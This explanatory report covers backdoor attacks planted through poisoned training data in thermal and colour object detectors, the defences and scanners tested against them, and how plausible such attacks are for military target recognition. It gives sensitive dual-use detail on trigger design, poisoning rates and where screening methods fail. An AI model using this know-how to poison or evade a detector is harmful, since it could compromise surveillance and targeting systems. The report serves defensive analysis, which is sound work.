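Ordinary retraining can leave a backdoor working in detectors that use colour images. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning, pruning and combinations of the two on three types of detector, using about 5% of the clean training data. The best of these methods left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on everyday photographs and 65.3% on traffic signs. Clean images never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the network responds to it.

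Their own method supplies that reason. It takes a clean image, picks an object that the detector finds correctly, and computes a faint change to the pixels inside the object's box that makes the detector miss or misclassify it. No pixel changes by more than 8 levels out of 255. A backdoored network already has an easy route to these errors, so the change tends to exploit it. Training then teaches the network to detect the altered object anyway. The loss includes two extra terms,

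ln(1 + e^(τ − s)) + ln(1 + e^(w − τ))

where s is the score for the true class, w the highest score for any wrong class, and τ the score at which the detector reports an object. Lowering this loss pushes the true class above the threshold and the wrong classes below it. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger or whether the attack hides objects or relabels them.

This cut the median success rate to 16.3% on the photographs and 3.7% on the signs, while clean mAP fell by at most about a tenth. The repaired models correctly detected 67.6% and 86.1% of the marked objects. Hidden objects were harder to recover than relabelled ones. Disappearance attacks still succeeded 37.9% and 25.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% and 1.4% for misclassification attacks.

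The method needed only 500 clean photographs or 100 clean traffic scenes, and with a quarter as many it still worked better than the ordinary methods did with the full number. The owner of a thermal detector could record and label that many images with a trusted camera. The colour trigger was a plain blue square, about as simple as a grey block, so the method might also work on thermal images. There seems to be no published test of this.

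### Searching the model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, the third defence that Yin and colleagues tried, attempts to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign other images to that class. Turning a picture of a bus into a "person" normally takes a large change, but a backdoor makes a small patch enough. The method then measures how unusual each class's patch size is:

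index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their own median. Suppose seven classes need patches of 40, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 100 and the MAD is 10, so the class that needs only 40 pixels has an index of about 4. Anything above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

To use Neural Cleanse on a detector, Yin and colleagues cut the objects out of the FLIR images and labelled them separately. They tested one object-affecting and one range-affecting model, both of which relabelled cars as people. The index for "car" was 1.22 for the first model and 1.77 for the second, so Neural Cleanse missed both backdoors.

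Neural Cleanse was a poor match for these attacks. The trigger produces the label "person", so that class should have had the suspiciously small patch, but the researchers highlight "car". The outcome is the same, because they report no index above 2 for any other class. Neural Cleanse also looks for a patch that works on objects of every class, while this trigger was trained only on cars. In the range-affecting attack, the strip is usually outside the car, so a close crop would exclude it. Attacks that make objects disappear have no target class to search for.

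ODSCAN, a 2024 scanner built for detectors, looks for a single-coloured patch that turns one class into another. In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested it on 216 backdoored colour-image detectors, and it missed every one. They say this is because their attacks affected every object in the scene and some triggers were patterned. A grey block that turns cars into people fits ODSCAN's assumptions much better, so ODSCAN might work on a thermal detector where Neural Cleanse failed.

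Other tools still work only on classifiers. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) inspect only the weights of a network's final layer, where training on triggered images tends to leave unusual values for the attacker's target class. Their scanner caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored classifiers and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean ones. It took about a millisecond per model, whereas Neural Cleanse can need over eight days for a model with 250 classes. But a detector backdoored to miss cars has no target class, so these unusual values might be missing or take a different form.

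*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for triggers without looking inside the model. The search starts with a random patch, repeatedly changes its pixels, shape or position, and keeps changes that make the classifier misclassify more images. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the patch less effective, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one. The paper reports nearly perfect detection on classifiers.

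### Changing the temperature and watching for a jump

A similar search should be easier in thermal images, because a plain thermal trigger has few properties. A tester could paste rectangles onto cars in clean thermal images at 16 grey levels, 5 sizes and 9 positions, which makes 720 combinations. Trying each on 200 cars would take 144,000 runs of the detector, or 24 minutes at 100 images a second.

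The tester would then plot the share of cars missed against the grey level of the rectangle. With an untampered detector, that share should change gradually, while a backdoor that responds only to certain temperatures should produce a jump. In the model that Yin and colleagues pruned, the attack's success rate fell from 95.41% inside the chosen range to 5.90% outside it. A tester who didn't know the range could find the same jump by trying every grey level, provided the rectangle's size and position were roughly right.

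This search is still a proposal, since those figures come from researchers who had planted the backdoor themselves. A backdoor trained without counterexamples might show no jump, because it can respond across most of the grey scale. The tester would therefore need to run an untampered detector on the same images, which would also show how many cars the rectangles hide just by covering them. The search would miss any kind of trigger that nobody thought to try, such as a strip some distance from the car.

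One test could use a real plate, heated slowly in front of the camera while its temperature and the camera's raw output are recorded. The raw output is needed because automatic gain control can change the plate's grey level abruptly. A jump in the detector's output with no matching jump in the image would be suspicious.

### Checking what the detector almost reports

Wang and colleagues found that poisoning shifts the mix of classes among the candidate boxes a detector produces before it discards weak ones and duplicates. The shift appears even in clean images. Their method, DistScan, counts the candidates in each class and compares their shares with those in the training labels. It measures the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart.

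DistScan classified 96.99% of models correctly on average, across two colour datasets, two detectors and three attacks. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each alarm threshold to give the best accuracy on the models they were testing. They also tested other attacks and detectors, including attacks from *BadDet*. For these, they measured the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. DistScan scored 0.87 and ODSCAN 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

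The direction of the shift also indicated the type of attack. Attacks that relabelled objects produced too many candidates of the target class, while attacks that hid a class produced too few of it. A poisoned thermal detector might therefore produce too few candidate cars or too many candidate people.

But the comparison depends on correct counts of the training labels. Suppose a dataset shows 10,000 cars and 10,000 people, and an attacker relabels 2,000 of the cars as people. The labels now list 8,000 cars and 12,000 people. A buyer who relies on these counts would expect the detector to favour people, and might overlook the shift that reveals the backdoor. Thermal drift could also make a clean detector look backdoored. A detector trained in February might produce an odd mix of candidates in August, so the test images should resemble the training images.

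The method's accuracy also depends on how the tester prepares the images. On Faster R-CNN, accuracy in one dataset was 96.30% with cropped objects and 67.59% with full images, while YOLOv5 did better with full images.

### Screening images as they arrive

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method that checks for triggers while the detector is in use. TRACE blends each incoming image with a series of faint background pictures and runs the detector on every version. The detector's confidence in a real object usually varies between versions, because detectors rely partly on context, such as the road around a car. When a trigger makes the detector report an object that isn't there, the confidence barely changes.

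A hidden object has no confidence score to track, so TRACE also adds small foreground patches to the image and treats unusually unstable detections as another warning. The researchers report a 30% improvement over earlier methods in separating triggered images from clean ones, across seven attacks in colour images. Dunnett and colleagues object that running the detector several times on every image takes too much computing for routine use.

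Blending in a background picture could switch off a temperature-controlled trigger and make the hidden car reappear. If a plate has a grey level of 200 and the background has a level of 50 at that point, a blend with 15% of the background gives 177.5, which is outside the trigger's range of 192 to 255. A car that appears only when someone slightly darkens the image would be a strong clue to a backdoor, but TRACE's usual signs of a trigger might not hold.

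### Inspecting the training images

If the buyer has the training data, the backdoor may be easiest to find there. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that screening datasets works against many patch attacks that use wrong labels, but warn that defences for classifiers don't automatically carry over to detectors. Yin and colleagues didn't test data inspection, so the checks below are proposals for thermal images, though the general approach has been used on colour images.

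Reviewers can start by looking for cars with no label or the wrong one. Yin and colleagues' attack worked most of the time with 2% of the images poisoned. At that rate, a random sample of 150 images has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image. The reviewer still has to notice it, which is hard because clean datasets also have missing labels, especially for small or partly hidden cars.

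Software could check every image. A detector trained on separate, trusted data would list the cars it finds that have no matching label, and the reviewer would look for something they have in common. In unpoisoned data, cars with a bright rectangle on them should lack labels about as often as other cars. In data poisoned to make cars disappear, nearly all the cars with the attacker's block would lack labels. The share would be about three-quarters if the attacker had added counterexamples in the proportions that Yin and colleagues used.

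A map of missing labels could be more useful for the range-affecting attack. Yin and colleagues placed the digital strip at the same point in every poisoned image, so the missing labels would cluster in a circle around that point. None of these label checks would catch a clean-label attack, in which every label stays plausible.

Digital blocks may also be too uniform. The HTI-301 camera has a rated noise level of less than 0.06°C. In a scene that spans 30 degrees, one grey level covers about 0.12 degrees, so noise near that limit would occasionally make neighbouring pixels on an even surface differ by one level. A block of 400 identical mid-grey pixels would therefore be very unlikely in an unprocessed image. But compression and noise reduction can smooth out this variation, and areas that the camera clips to pure black or white are uniform in unaltered images too. A photograph of a real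 plate would pass this check.

Raw camera readings allow a stricter test because, even with gain control, pixels with equal raw values in one frame should come out nearly the same grey, unless the camera adjusts contrast locally. A light rectangle in the 8-bit image with no counterpart in the raw file would show that somebody had edited the image. If the rectangle also appears in the raw file, the reviewer can check whether its temperature is plausible. For example, a 60°C patch on the door of a parked car on a cold night would need an explanation.

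Some datasets pair each thermal image with a colour image of the same scene. In daylight scenes, a colour detector could find cars that the thermal labels leave out. The detector would have to be trained on other data, because an attacker who removed a car's thermal label might have removed its colour label as well.

### What a colour camera adds

A colour camera can also help while the detector is in use. The simplest arrangement is to run separate thermal and colour detectors and report an object if either finds it. Suppose a heated plate hides 95% of marked cars from the thermal detector, and the colour detector, which nobody has tampered with, misses 10% of cars by day. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss only 9.5% of the marked cars. At night, when the thermal camera matters most, the colour detector might miss 80% of cars, and both would then miss 76% of the marked ones.

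When an attack relabels cars instead of hiding them, the two detectors give different classes for the same object. The system could flag the disagreement, although ordinary errors would cause some false alarms.

Many systems combine the two images more closely. Early fusion merges the images before the network processes them, mid-fusion merges the features that two branches of a network extract, and late fusion merges the boxes from two detectors. A marking that changes only the heat image leaves the colour image unchanged, so it should have less influence on the combined result. For example, against an untampered detector, Kim and colleagues' low-emissivity films did far less harm alone than with a colour pattern.

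Poisoning could weaken the protection a second camera gives. If a fused network trains on pairs of thermal and colour images in which every car with a warm block has lost its label, it can learn to ignore cars with the block even when they look ordinary in the colour image. It is safer to keep a separate colour detector trained on data from a different source, so that tampering with one dataset can't affect both detectors.

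### Paired triggers in colour and heat

An attacker can also put a trigger in both images, as Jiao and colleagues did against a segmentation network that uses colour and thermal images together. On the FMB street scenes, poisoning about 60 of the 1,220 training pairs (5%) was enough for a success rate of about 80% to 88%, whether the attacker's chosen label for the marked car was person, vegetation, road or sky.

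A fainter version, with the colour texture at 10% opacity and the thermal checkerboard at 20%, worked almost as well. Its success rate was 85.13% at the same poisoning rate, but fell to 24.68% at a 1% poisoning rate, well below the rate for the opaque pair. The network apparently needs more examples to learn a faint trigger.

Jiao and colleagues call the triggers physically realisable but did not build them. The thermal half, an 8 × 8 checkerboard, could be hard to reproduce. At full opacity, its squares alternate between the darkest and lightest greys, so in a scene ranging from 20 to 50°C, neighbouring squares would have to differ in apparent temperature by about 30 degrees, with little heat spreading between them. The faint version would need much less contrast, but a camera might not record it clearly.

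Their results also don't show whether a trigger in the thermal image alone could control a fused network, because they never reduced either half of the trigger below 10% opacity.

### Clothing that hides people from both cameras

Clothing made to fool untampered detectors provides physical evidence that one object can mislead both cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made shirts and trousers from printed fabric and aluminium film. An algorithm divided the surface into squares 25 millimetres wide and assigned each one either print or a covering of film. The print affects the colour image, and the film looks different from the fabric in the thermal one.

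The researchers filmed five volunteers wearing the clothes indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. They sampled 5,220 image pairs from 116 videos. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
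| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Colour only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

The random patterns used the same materials and had almost no effect, so the attack's success came from the optimised design. Eight defences against adversarial patterns, including compressing the images and training on attacked examples, left the success rate at 70% or more. The tests didn't involve a backdoor, but they show that cheap materials can produce a controlled pattern for both cameras at once. A trained trigger would probably need only a much simpler pattern, since the network would learn to respond to it.

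The fused detectors missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector did. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the colour and thermal detectors both missed the wearer at once, but their separate miss rates imply that it was between 25.6% and 61.2% of the time, or 39.4% if the misses were independent. A system that accepts a detection from either camera misses only when both detectors do, so it would have missed the wearer less often than any of the fused detectors in the table.

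Separate colour and thermal detectors also resisted clothing optimised against a single fused detector. In digital tests, such clothing fooled them at most 1% of the time, but clothing optimised against all four arrangements together fooled them 96.2% of the time.

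## How plausible is this threat to military target recognition?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a backdoor in a military target detector, with a thermal trigger or any other kind. DARPA, the US defence research agency, writes on its page for *SABER*, a programme to test military AI against attack, that attacks of this sort "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". This is only weak evidence of safety, because the victim of a successful backdoor might never notice it, and an army that did notice would have good reason to keep quiet.

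For a marking to fool a military detector, five things would have to happen:

1. The attacker gets access to the training data, or to a pretrained model that the developer builds on.
2. Nobody notices the altered labels.
3. The backdoor survives any later retraining.
4. The marking appears clearly to the sensor at the right moment.
5. A person or a machine acts on the detector's output.

Nobody has the data to estimate these probabilities, but we can use hypothetical numbers to see how they combine. If each step had a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about 3% of the time. With an 80% chance for each step, all five would happen about 33% of the time.

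The threat depends heavily on how many developers train on the same images. Suppose 20 developers share a dataset, and each step again has an even chance of success. The first two steps succeed or fail for all 20 developers together, and there is a 25% chance that both succeed. If the other three steps succeed or fail independently for each developer, the attack has about a 23% chance of working against at least one of them, although the attacker might not know which.

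### Where military infrared images come from

In 2020, someone planning DARPA programmes asked DSIAC, a US defence information centre, what infrared images were available. The reply, *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020), listed two government collections and two civilian ones. The most tightly controlled, at Eglin Air Force Base, has images of US and foreign vehicles with engines hot and cold, at all hours and against many backgrounds. Much of it is classified, and contractors need a government sponsor to endorse their request.

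The civilian sets were the FLIR driving images and a pedestrian set from the South China University of Technology, whose 211,011 labelled frames anyone can download. Military researchers could evidently use civilian images, but the list doesn't show that any fielded detector was trained on them.

The fourth collection was the US Army's mid-wave vehicle set. The Army has approved it for public release, but DSIAC makes the final decision on who gets it. The 185-gigabyte package includes the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background. In 2023, Poster and colleagues called it the largest public thermal dataset of military and civilian vehicles, but it has only about 18 minutes of thermal video per vehicle, or some 30,000 nearly repetitive frames.

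This scarcity encourages researchers to reuse the same few sets and to generate synthetic images. *Synthetically generated image dataset for military relevant machine learning experiments* (Vanstone, 2023) introduced desertSim, a public set of more than 47,000 computer-generated infrared images of armoured vehicles with different engine states, at different times of day and in varied clutter. Researchers can train a detector on these images and test it on a public set of real ones.

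Synthetic images can also inherit problems from real ones. Poster and colleagues describe an earlier team that used simulation software to build new thermal scenes from real vehicle recordings. If someone had altered the recordings, the change could have spread to every scene built from them. But because the software places each vehicle, a laboratory that generates its own images can regenerate the labels and compare them with the originals.

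The war in Ukraine has made real images less scarce. Allies and companies had sought this data because it is crucial for training, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). More than 100 Ukrainian companies now use a shared platform that includes thermal images of aerial targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom to train AI models*. In August 2026, Britain secured access to a separate Ukrainian database. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes images of tanks, artillery and infantry from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

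RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine gives allies thousands of hours of battlefield footage to train military AI* (2026) reports that a US start-up also offers half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video, though it's unclear how much is thermal. Resilience Media describes a shift from giving single vendors historical data to letting many vendors train on a continuously updated pool. More images are now available, but more developers depend on the same source.

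The platforms do have controls. Developers must pass a security check to use the aerial-target data, according to C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom to Accelerate Military AI and C-UAS Development*. Foreign partners train models without direct access to classified information, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI to Give Allies a Military Edge*.

These rules mainly protect secrecy. A poisoner has to change the data, and users who are allowed to train on it may not be allowed to edit it, so a dataset with 100 users doesn't necessarily have 100 potential poisoners. But a partner who can see only some of the images can't check the rest for tampering.

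### Could altered labels go unnoticed?

Crude tampering would be fairly easy to find in the Army set. Each short video follows one known vehicle, so a run of frames with no box, or with a different class, would stand out.

The original labels contain errors that could hide smaller, deliberate changes. People drew boxes in some frames and software tracked the vehicle in between, but at long range the tracker sometimes drifted off the target. Poster and colleagues calculated new boxes from the recorded positions of the vehicles, so tampering with the original boxes would not have affected their detectors. They also published the corrected boxes, so later users have a second set of labels to protect.

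Battlefield footage is harder to check because nobody has an independent count of the vehicles in millions of frames. Some vehicles are half hidden or only a few pixels wide, and even an honest annotator will miss some of them.

An attacker could also poison images without changing their labels, which is called a clean-label attack. NIST considers these attacks more realistic than attacks that change labels, but notes that they typically need more poisoned images. It also notes that screening works best when a large share of the data is poisoned, so a more reliable backdoor is often easier to find. No clean-label attack on a thermal detector seems to have been published.

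Tampering could begin with the scene itself, before any image is recorded. A diagram in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight weak points in a military AI system, including the scene from which sensors collect training images. In wartime, the enemy controls how its own vehicles look and could add markings to them. But annotators would still label a marked truck as a truck, so the marking alone would not plant the backdoor that Yin and colleagues tested. At most, the network might learn an accidental shortcut, as it could with identification panels.

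### Would the backdoor survive retraining?

A developer might start with a detector trained on civilian images and retrain it on military ones. NIST describes "latent" backdoors designed to survive when a developer retrains only the last few layers on clean data. Military developers may well retrain more than that. Poster and colleagues, for example, trained most of their detectors for 300 passes through the Army images.

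Backdoors in colour detectors often survived retraining on ordinary clean images, but those detectors kept the same classes. A military developer would replace "car" and "person" with particular vehicles, and might also switch from long-wave to mid-wave images. Nobody appears to have tested whether a thermal trigger learned on civilian cars would still hide an armoured vehicle after such a change. Some developers may not need a pretrained model. In an earlier study that Poster and colleagues describe, shallower networks trained from scratch did slightly better on the Army images than a deeper pretrained one.

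Poisoning the military images directly avoids the change of classes, but clean images added later could dilute the poison. In Yin and colleagues' digital tests, the attack's success rate was about 40 percentage points lower at 1% poisoning than at 5%. Diluting the poison from 5% to 1% would take enough clean images to make the dataset five times as large. That much growth is unrealistic for the Army set but feasible for a pool that grows every day. The success rate might fall by less than 40 points, because the number of poisoned images could matter as well as their share.

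### Would the sensor see the marking?

An attacker can mark its own vehicles at any time, which is easier than marking an opponent's. Weather and camera settings can still reduce the marking's contrast, and in long-range military images the marking may also be too small to trigger the backdoor.

In the Army's thermal images, Poster and colleagues measured an average vehicle bounding box of about 61 by 24 pixels at 1 kilometre and 12 by 4 at 5 kilometres. A marking with sides one-fifth as long as the box's, the default in Yin and colleagues' experiments, would cover about 12 by 5 pixels at 1 kilometre. At 5 kilometres, it would cover about 2 by 1, and a network could hardly distinguish it from a hot exhaust. A marking is therefore a more plausible threat when the camera is close to the vehicle than when it is several kilometres away.

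### Does anyone act on the output?

The public evidence is strongest for this step. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says AI and computer vision are now used for drone guidance, targeting and controlling autonomous firing positions. It also reports that interceptor drones already find and destroy attack drones autonomously. With such systems, a person may not have time to correct a missed or misclassified target.

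A trigger is less dependable when a person watches the thermal video, because that person can still see the vehicle. An operator with one screen might well notice a tank with no box around it. But an analyst who uses the detector to select a few frames from thousands of hours of video would probably never see the frames it didn't select.

### What official guidance covers

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by six agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, advises defence contractors and others on protecting training data. It recommends recording where data came from in a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite. It also says that whoever revises the data should sign the new version, which would suit a case like the corrected Army boxes. To detect tampering, it recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that change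 if anyone alters the file. It also recommends that suppliers formally certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, so it can't detect poisoning that happened earlier. A supplier's certificate has a similar limit, because it covers only compromises the supplier knows about. These controls work best against tampering in storage or transit, and much less well against an insider who labels the images.

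The speed of a change in a model's performance is a poor guide to thermal backdoors, although the agencies also suggest that slow changes more likely indicate drift and abrupt ones an attack. Thermal crossover can make a detector miss many more objects within hours without any attack, and a well-made backdoor causes no obvious change until its trigger appears.

DARPA's SABER programme is the clearest public plan for testing such attacks. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) commits the agency to testing "poisoned data pipelines" but doesn't guarantee that the defending teams will train on data the attackers have poisoned. The exercises involve an autonomous ground vehicle and a drone with a colour camera and possibly a thermal one. The attackers get different amounts of information about the system in different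 tests, and DARPA judges the attackers partly by their effect on a human supervisor's decisions.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers had complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The agency's 24-month programme, which was due to start in November 2025, would fill this gap. Its findings may not become public, however, because participants need DARPA's approval to publish and the exercises require secret clearance.

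### The case for taking the threat seriously

The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that changed labels and clean-label attacks could compromise US systems for surveillance and targeting. Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue more broadly that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy. Neither shows that a state has poisoned a target detector.

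The strongest reason for concern is that one successful intrusion could affect many systems for years. Good thermal images of military vehicles are hard to replace, so developers keep using them and build new datasets from old ones. An attacker could also get in through a pretrained model. The NSA guidance estimates that an attacker can often buy enough expired web domains to poison a large web-based image collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. Controlled military sets don't depend on such domains, but a military developer might download a model trained on a collection that does.

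Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to catch the backdoor. Someone inspecting the vehicle by eye might see only a panel or a patch of paint. Someone using a thermal camera could see the marking, but would have no particular reason to find a warm or cold rectangle suspicious.

Defenders can't rely on a general method for finding a backdoor inside the network. NIST cites research showing that, without extra assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature in the data.

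### The case that simpler deception would do

Armies can already hide vehicles or imitate them without altering anyone's training data. The table roughly compares the methods, based on how each one works rather than on a head-to-head test.

| Method | Needs access to training? | Needs a detector to design against? | Can fool a person watching thermal video? | Works if the developer replaces the model? |
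|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal camouflage | No | No | Often | Usually |
| Decoy | No | No | Often | Usually |
| Adversarial patch | No | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Backdoor trigger | Yes | No | No | Only if the new model has the backdoor too |

Camouflage and decoys look effective because they change the evidence that both people and detectors rely on. Bastian used camouflage and a decoy to illustrate a hypothetical attack on infrared target recognition.

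Criminals who attack civilian AI systems also tend to use simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial system that detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing an optimised pattern. But a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the sample probably over-represents crude attempts. Fraudsters also have less time and money than an intelligence service.

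The SABER programme's measure of an attack's effectiveness makes this trade-off explicit:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the share of the target system's normal performance that remains under attack, and T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled for comparison. The θs are weights that add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose a backdoor cuts performance to 0.2 but scores 0.9 on time and 0.8 on cost, while camouflage cuts performance only to 0.5 but scores 0.1 on both. With equal weights, R is about 1.6 for the backdoor and 4.3 for the camouflage. If only performance counts, R is 5 for the backdoor and 2 for the camouflage. The example shows why a patient attacker who already has access to the data might choose differently from an army that needs to hide its vehicles within a week.

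Field trials could also reveal a backdoor, but only if something triggers it. A narrowly trained backdoor could go undetected in every trial, but it might also fail when the attacker needs it. A broader one is more likely to be triggered during testing by something ordinary, such as a hatch. The attacker has to choose between these risks in advance, usually without being able to try the marking on the finished system.

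Camouflage is probably a better choice than a backdoor for most armies most of the time. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker with an insider at a data supplier, especially if many developers use that supplier's images and some of their systems act without a person checking the video.
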